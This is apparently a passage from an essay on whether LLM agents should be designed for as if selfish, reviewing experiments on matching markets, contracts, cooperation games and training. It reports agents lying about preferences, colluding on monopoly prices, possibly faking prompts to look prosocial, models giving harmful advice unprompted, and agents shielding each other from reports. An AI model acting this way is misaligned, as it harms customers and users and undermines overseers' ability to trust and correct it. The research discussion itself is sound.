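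In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, the economist Milton Friedman (1953) answered the old complaint that economics treats people as selfish and money-grubbing by arguing that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic as long as the theory correctly predicts what it is meant to predict. An expert billiards player, for example, makes shots as if he could solve the equations for the balls' paths, although he can't. Firms may likewise act as if they calculated how to maximize profits, because those that fall too far short of maximizing them tend to go out of business.

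By this standard, the asocial model is good enough for some uses. It correctly predicts that pricing agents told to maximize profit may keep prices high at customers' expense, whether or not the agents want money. Friedman's point about failing firms also has a parallel in Willis and colleagues' simulations, where users copied the highest earners and selfish agents spread through large groups.

The standard objection is that people cannot predict from a theory's past success when it will stop working. The philosopher Daniel Hausman compared following Friedman's advice to buying a used car after a test drive without looking under the hood. For example, an obedient pricing agent and a self-interested one may set the same high prices, so we cannot tell from past prices which would keep charging them if its company asked for fair ones.

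### Hume's knaves

David Hume had a different reason for assuming selfishness. In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, he accepted the maxim that anyone designing a government should suppose every man a knave who cares only about his private interest, although he called it "false in fact". He thought honour restrains individuals but has much less effect on groups, because members of a party can count on their own side's approval when they serve its interests, and they soon learn to ignore their opponents' criticism. Under majority voting, an assembly with a selfish majority also acts as if none of its members cared about the public.

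Language-model agents could make this problem worse, because many of them may be copies of one model. Suppose five agents vote, and each has a 10% chance of being selfish. If these chances are independent, the probability of a selfish majority is about 0.9%. If all five run on the same model and are either all selfish or all unselfish, the probability is 10%.

The usual objection to Hume is the economist Bruno Frey's warning that a constitution for knaves may produce knaves. Hume's own example also depends on some people not being knaves. He asked why the House of Commons, which controlled the money, did not seize all the power. He answered that the crown could win over many members with paid offices, and that these members and the "honest and disinterested" ones together had enough votes to protect the constitution.

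### What the assumption buys

Suppose a buyer's agent pays into an account that releases the money only when the goods arrive. This rule protects the buyer whether the seller's agent is honest or selfish. It still works if a model update makes the seller's agent selfish, which is a real possibility because successive versions of a model can play the same game very differently. It also protects against a few bad participants, who can do a lot of damage in groups that rely on goodwill. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, replacing one of six cooperative agents made most groups miss their target.

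The alternative is to test agents and trust those that pass. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, propose estimating an agent's preferences from economic games before deployment. They add that the agent's certificate should expire, or require a new test, whenever its model, prompt, tools or field of use changes. Rules that also work for selfish agents reduce the harm if a test is skipped or misses something.

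### Do rules for selfish agents work on language models?

Such rules help only if agents respond to them as the designer expects. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tests this with matching mechanisms, which are procedures for pairing two sides of a market, such as students and schools. The five agents on each side ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. They all knew everyone's preferences, which makes it easier to gain by lying about one's own.

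One of the procedures was deferred acceptance. Each student applies to their favourite school, and each school provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and a school can drop its provisional student for one it ranks higher. A student cannot gain by submitting a false ranking.

Under the Boston mechanism, each acceptance is final. Suppose Ana prefers Hill School to Lake School, and Lake ranks her above Ben. If she applies to Hill and is rejected, Ben may already have taken the place at Lake, so she might have done better by listing Lake first. Under deferred acceptance, she would have displaced him.

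Deferred acceptance produced stable results at least 86% of the time in every setting tested. A result is stable if no student and school would both have preferred each other to the partners they got. When agents instead negotiated freely with randomly assigned partners, at most 60% of results were stable in any setting. Letting agents choose whom to negotiate with worked better, and in a few settings it worked about as well as deferred acceptance.

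The agents also submitted their true rankings more often than people did in comparable markets. Under deferred acceptance, they did so 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people. Under a variant that gives students better places on average but sometimes rewards lying, the figures were 87% and about 70%.

The asocial model predicts truthfulness under deferred acceptance, but an honest agent would also tell the truth. The Boston mechanism better distinguishes selfish agents from honest ones. Under it, the agents often lied, and many of the liars got a partner they preferred. However, they were acting on behalf of others, so the lies may reflect obedience. Some also named the mechanisms and their best strategies without being told either, so they may have been recalling textbook advice.

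The main exception was a mechanism called top trading cycles, in which students in effect trade their priority at one school for a place at another. Telling the truth is always a student's best strategy there too, but Gemini's rate of truth-telling was mostly only 70% to 90%. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the agents may have misunderstood the complicated rules. When students took turns choosing schools, in a random order, the agents told the truth 99% to 100% of the time. A rule designed for selfish agents may therefore fail with agents that do not understand it, whatever their motives.

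Hume's maxim of assuming that agents are selfish has the fewest drawbacks when the rules are strategy-proof, meaning that no agent can gain by lying. Such rules require the same behavior from honest and selfish agents, so the designer does not need to know which kind will take part, and honest agents lose nothing by following them.

### When incentives crowd out goodwill

Fines and rewards can have drawbacks beyond the money spent on them, because they may change how people see the situation. Bowles (2008), in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, reviewed 41 economic experiments on this question. According to Bowles, the usual approach to policy accepts that people have moral motives but assumes that incentives don't change them. Incentives strengthened moral motives in a few of the experiments but more often weakened them, an effect economists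 call crowding out.

The best-known example is a field study of six day-care centres in Haifa. When the centres began fining parents who collected their children late, parents came late twice as often. The centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but the lateness continued. One explanation is that parents had come to see lateness as something they could buy rather than as an imposition on the teachers.

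In another experiment, people in rural Colombia who depended on forests for their living played a game about how much to take from a shared forest. In the first eight rounds, they took an amount about midway between the selfish level and the level best for the group. Members of some groups could then talk to one another, though they could not make binding promises, and they took less. Other groups faced inspections and fines for taking too much, set low enough that a selfish player would still take more than was best for the group. These groups first cut back almost to the best level, but in the last three rounds they behaved almost entirely selfishly. They gave up only a fifth as much income to protect the forest as the groups that could talk.

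An incentive can keep reducing cooperation after it is removed. In a public goods game, after an effective incentive scheme was removed, people contributed 26% less than people who had never experienced it. Bowles suggests that incentives may have such effects because they suggest to people that selfishness is appropriate, make selfishness a habit, reduce people's sense of autonomy or show that someone distrusts them. In one experiment, people in the role of employees produced less when the employer set a minimum.

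The signalling explanation seems the most likely to apply to language models. Boston Review's *The Moral Economy*, which discusses Bowles's later book, describes how people can infer from an incentive what kind of situation they are in, and so which preferences to apply. Appropriateness theory makes nearly the same prediction about language models. A fine could make a shared project look like a business deal, and an agent that had been doing its fair share might start doing only the minimum needed to comply.

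There is little direct evidence on language models, and it is mixed. Teo found that an option to punish free riders slightly lowered contributions by small Qwen models, whereas it raises people's contributions. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral 7B's average score on a set of tasks fell from 5.11 to 5.01 when the prompt offered money and to 4.99 when it threatened punishment. But a prompt about purpose also lowered the score, to 5.03, so the incentives may not have been the cause. And the experiment measured task performance, not cooperation.

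Payment had the opposite effect in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, where agents needed information from each other to complete tasks. Offering $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each truthful message more than doubled o3's performance and raised that of GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 by 50% to 80%. However, these models had been reluctant to cooperate before they were paid, so there was little goodwill for payment to reduce.

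A proper test would follow the Haifa example. Experimenters could have agents play a public goods game, fine free riders in half of the groups, remove the fine and then compare contributions. They should test agents both with and without records of the earlier rounds. The fine cannot have a lasting effect on a model that starts a new conversation without those records and has not been retrained. It could affect the later work of agents with long memories or models that developers train on the records.

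### When a contract cannot cover everything

Incentives may also fail to influence some important behaviour. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two firms' agents build software together. The firms can require each agent to contribute by contract, but they cannot measure its effort. Two selfish agents will therefore contribute but do poor work, although each would be better off if both worked hard.

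Huang and colleagues ask whether agents that care about each other could do better. They give each agent this utility function:

utility = own payoff + λ × total payoff of all agents

If an agent's utility is its own payoff plus λ times both players' total payoff, a selfish agent has a λ of zero. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 6λ and defecting is worth 5 + 5λ, so cooperating is better if λ is above 2. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting is worth 1 + 2λ, so cooperating is better if λ is above one third. An agent with a λ above 2 therefore prefers to cooperate whatever the other player does.

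This is the same two-thirds threshold as before. The total includes the agent's own payoff, so an agent with a λ of 2 gives its own points a weight of 3 and the other's points a weight of 2.

A contract can replace some of this concern for others, but only if it can detect defection. Suppose the contract makes anyone who defects against a cooperator pay the cooperator a fine. Each point of the fine lowers the required λ by one. With a fine of 1.5 points, a λ above 0.5 is enough, and with a fine above 2 points, even selfish agents cooperate.

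### The assumption behind the proof

Huang and colleagues prove that, under one key assumption, every admissible contract leaves selfish agents with a lower total on average than they could have achieved. The average loss is at least the probability of the rarest situation times the smallest loss from any outcome short of the best. For example, if every situation has a probability of at least 5% and every outcome short of the best loses at least 4 points, the average loss is at least 0.2 points.

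The assumption is that, whatever contract the designer chooses, situations will sometimes arise in which none of the best outcomes is a Nash equilibrium for selfish agents. This is close to the conclusion, because whenever selfish agents cannot settle on a best outcome, they lose something.

A contract that cannot distinguish between situations need not cause such a loss. A courier paid for each parcel delivered on time will avoid a closed road even if the contract does not mention it. Huang and colleagues show that their assumption holds in strict social dilemmas if cheating leaves the same evidence as honest work, or if the gain from cheating exceeds the largest possible penalty. The assumption fails if the contract can cover everything or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome.

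Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a broader objection to theories of incomplete contracts, arguing that people can write a good contract without describing every future situation if they can foresee the possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. Other economists doubt that people can meet these conditions in practice. The theorem therefore explains when contracts will fall short, but how often they do is an empirical question.

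If λ is high enough and the agents can recognize the best outcome, that outcome becomes an equilibrium, but there may be others. Suppose two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. If each expects the other to hunt hares, neither will go after the stag, however much they care about their total payoff, so they also need to trust each other.

### Contracts and prosocial agents in experiments

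Huang and colleagues tested the theory with GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. In 30 one-shot scenarios for each type of game, two agents chose whether to cooperate and how much effort to put in, but contracts could not depend on effort. The table shows how often the pair achieved the highest possible total, averaged over the five models.

| | Told to be selfish | No instruction either way | Told to maximize the group's total |
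|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, no contract | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced contract | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced contract | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |
| Stag hunt, no contract | 15.1% | 28.1% | 100.0% |
| Stag hunt, unenforced contract | 16.7% | 94.4% | 99.5% |
| Stag hunt, enforced contract | 32.1% | 82.4% | 97.7% |

Agents told to be selfish behaved as the theory predicts. With an enforced contract, they usually cooperated but made little effort, because the contract did not cover effort. In simpler versions without hidden effort, they came within 16 percentage points of the prosocial agents, a gap that could be due to chance.

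The results in the middle column are more encouraging than Huang and colleagues' conclusion that contracts are not enough. Agents with no instruction either way did nearly as well as prosocial ones once they had a contract, even an unenforced one, even though a selfish agent has no reason to keep an unenforceable promise in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

Huang and colleagues also estimated each model's λ from its play in the simpler games, with no contract and no instruction about whose payoff to maximize. The estimate was at least 4.1 for GPT-4o, but between 0 and 0.11 for the other four models. Gemma 4 31B's estimate was zero, yet with an unenforced contract it achieved the best total in every prisoner's dilemma. A model can therefore look entirely selfish in one game and keep its promises in another. The contract may have worked just by telling the agents what to do, but a selfish agent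 would have ignored it.

These results are only weak evidence of crowding out. Enforcement barely changed how well the prosocial agents did, but their instructions may have been too explicit for a contract to undermine. Agents without instructions did worse in the stag hunt when the contract was enforced than when it was not. But results varied widely between models, and the enforced contracts may just have been badly written.

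Huang and colleagues then let agents write contracts in a version of the GovSim fishing game. Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 units and made the fish stock last about four months longer. Unenforced contracts raised the catch by only about 30 units, and enforced ones did not raise it at all. Under enforced contracts, selfish agents still tried to exceed the limit in 28% of rounds. The contracts did poorly partly because they were badly drafted. The agents often set catch limits far too low, and when a contract was clearly inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds.

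### The risks of prosocial agents

Prosocial agents are easy to exploit. An agent with λ above 2 cooperates even with a known defector, so it gets 0 points and the defector gets 5. Huang and colleagues warn that a single selfish agent can make a shared resource collapse while gaining more than the others.

They suggest that agents could inspect each other's code for evidence of prosociality before agreeing to work together. This is simplest when prosociality comes from a sentence in the prompt, as it did in their experiments. It would be much harder if prosociality came from training, or if an agent could show a false prompt. Until such checks are reliable, prosocial agents need some of the protection that Hume wanted for citizens.

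Prosocial agents can also harm people outside their group. In a pricing simulation by Chen and colleagues, two GPT-4o agents told not to undermine profits cooperated, and their prices drifted towards the monopoly price and sometimes exceeded it. A high λ would not prevent this if the total left out the customers. A version of GPT-4o trained on Kantian reasoning resisted stable collusion, so the kind of concern for others matters as well as its strength.

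### Selfishness as a result of training

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) that common training methods make uncooperative systems likely. On this view, developers could produce an asocial agent without meaning to.

In most training, the world does not respond to the system. The text is fixed, the model that scores the answers is frozen, and the benchmarks stay the same as the system improves. Trivedi and colleagues call this approach solipsistic because it rests on three hidden assumptions: the system does not affect its surroundings, conditions after release will match those in training, and other agents are patterns to predict rather than parties who will adapt.

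In their example, booking agents in San Francisco make reservations that their users may not need. Suppose 80 groups want dinner and the restaurants have 100 tables. If each group's agent tries to hold two tables until the last minute, 50 groups will hold all 100 tables. Thirty groups will find nothing, and 50 tables will stay empty.

Restaurants may respond by overbooking, so that a reservation no longer guarantees a table. Trivedi and colleagues call the agents' strategy self-undermining, because the more aggressively agents exploit a pattern in past data, the faster others adapt and destroy the pattern. They call the resulting difference between performance in training and in use a train-test-deploy gap.

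The booking agents did what their users wanted, but they behaved like asocial maximizers. In a fixed training world, harm to others never affects an agent's own results, so this kind of training gives it no reason to avoid causing harm.

The argument is plausible, but Trivedi and colleagues do not test it experimentally. They use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones. An agent could be generous and still be bad at this, so their conclusion does not imply that future systems will be selfish.

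Pretraining makes that further conclusion harder to defend. Trivedi and colleagues criticize training on fixed data, but pretraining, which uses a fixed body of text, is probably a major source of the sharing and reciprocity seen in current models. They could reply that these habits come from societies without AI and may not last once people and other agents start adapting to AI.

They recommend testing systems with partners that adapt. Training with such partners would teach an agent that its actions have consequences, but the agent might learn to cooperate only while others can retaliate. To find out, developers could train one copy of a model with fixed partners and another with partners that learn, then compare how much each gives to a stranger who cannot respond. If the second copy gave more, its training would have taught it more than how to avoid retaliation.

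### Choosing the model by purpose

A safety planner can prepare for asocial agents without thinking them likely. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if an agent turned out to be asocial. The safeguard is worth its cost if the chance that the agent is asocial is above 1%. This is a good reason to take the AI-risk argument seriously even though current agents often share and keep promises.

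But an asocial agent is not always the worst case. If a planner rewards agents for reporting each other's rule-breaking, a selfish agent would report it, but one that cared about the other agent might stay silent. The insecure-code models gave harmful advice without gaining anything by it, so removing incentives for harm would not have stopped them. Planners should therefore test safeguards against loyal, spiteful and erratic agents as well as selfish ones.

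The table shows where the asocial model helps and what can go wrong when people rely on it.

| Purpose | Does the asocial model help? | Which error does it risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting current agents | Sometimes, mainly when agents have instructions to maximize profit or users copy the highest earners | Expecting selfishness from agents that share, keep promises or misunderstand the game |
| Designing rules | Yes, especially when the rules ask the same thing of honest and selfish agents | Weakening voluntary cooperation, or relying on contracts that miss important behaviour |
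| Safety planning | Yes, as one of several dangerous cases | Overlooking agents that cause harm without gaining from it or protect each other |
| Forecasting | Only as one possible outcome, with a stated cause such as training that ignores how others respond | Treating a possible outcome as the expected one |
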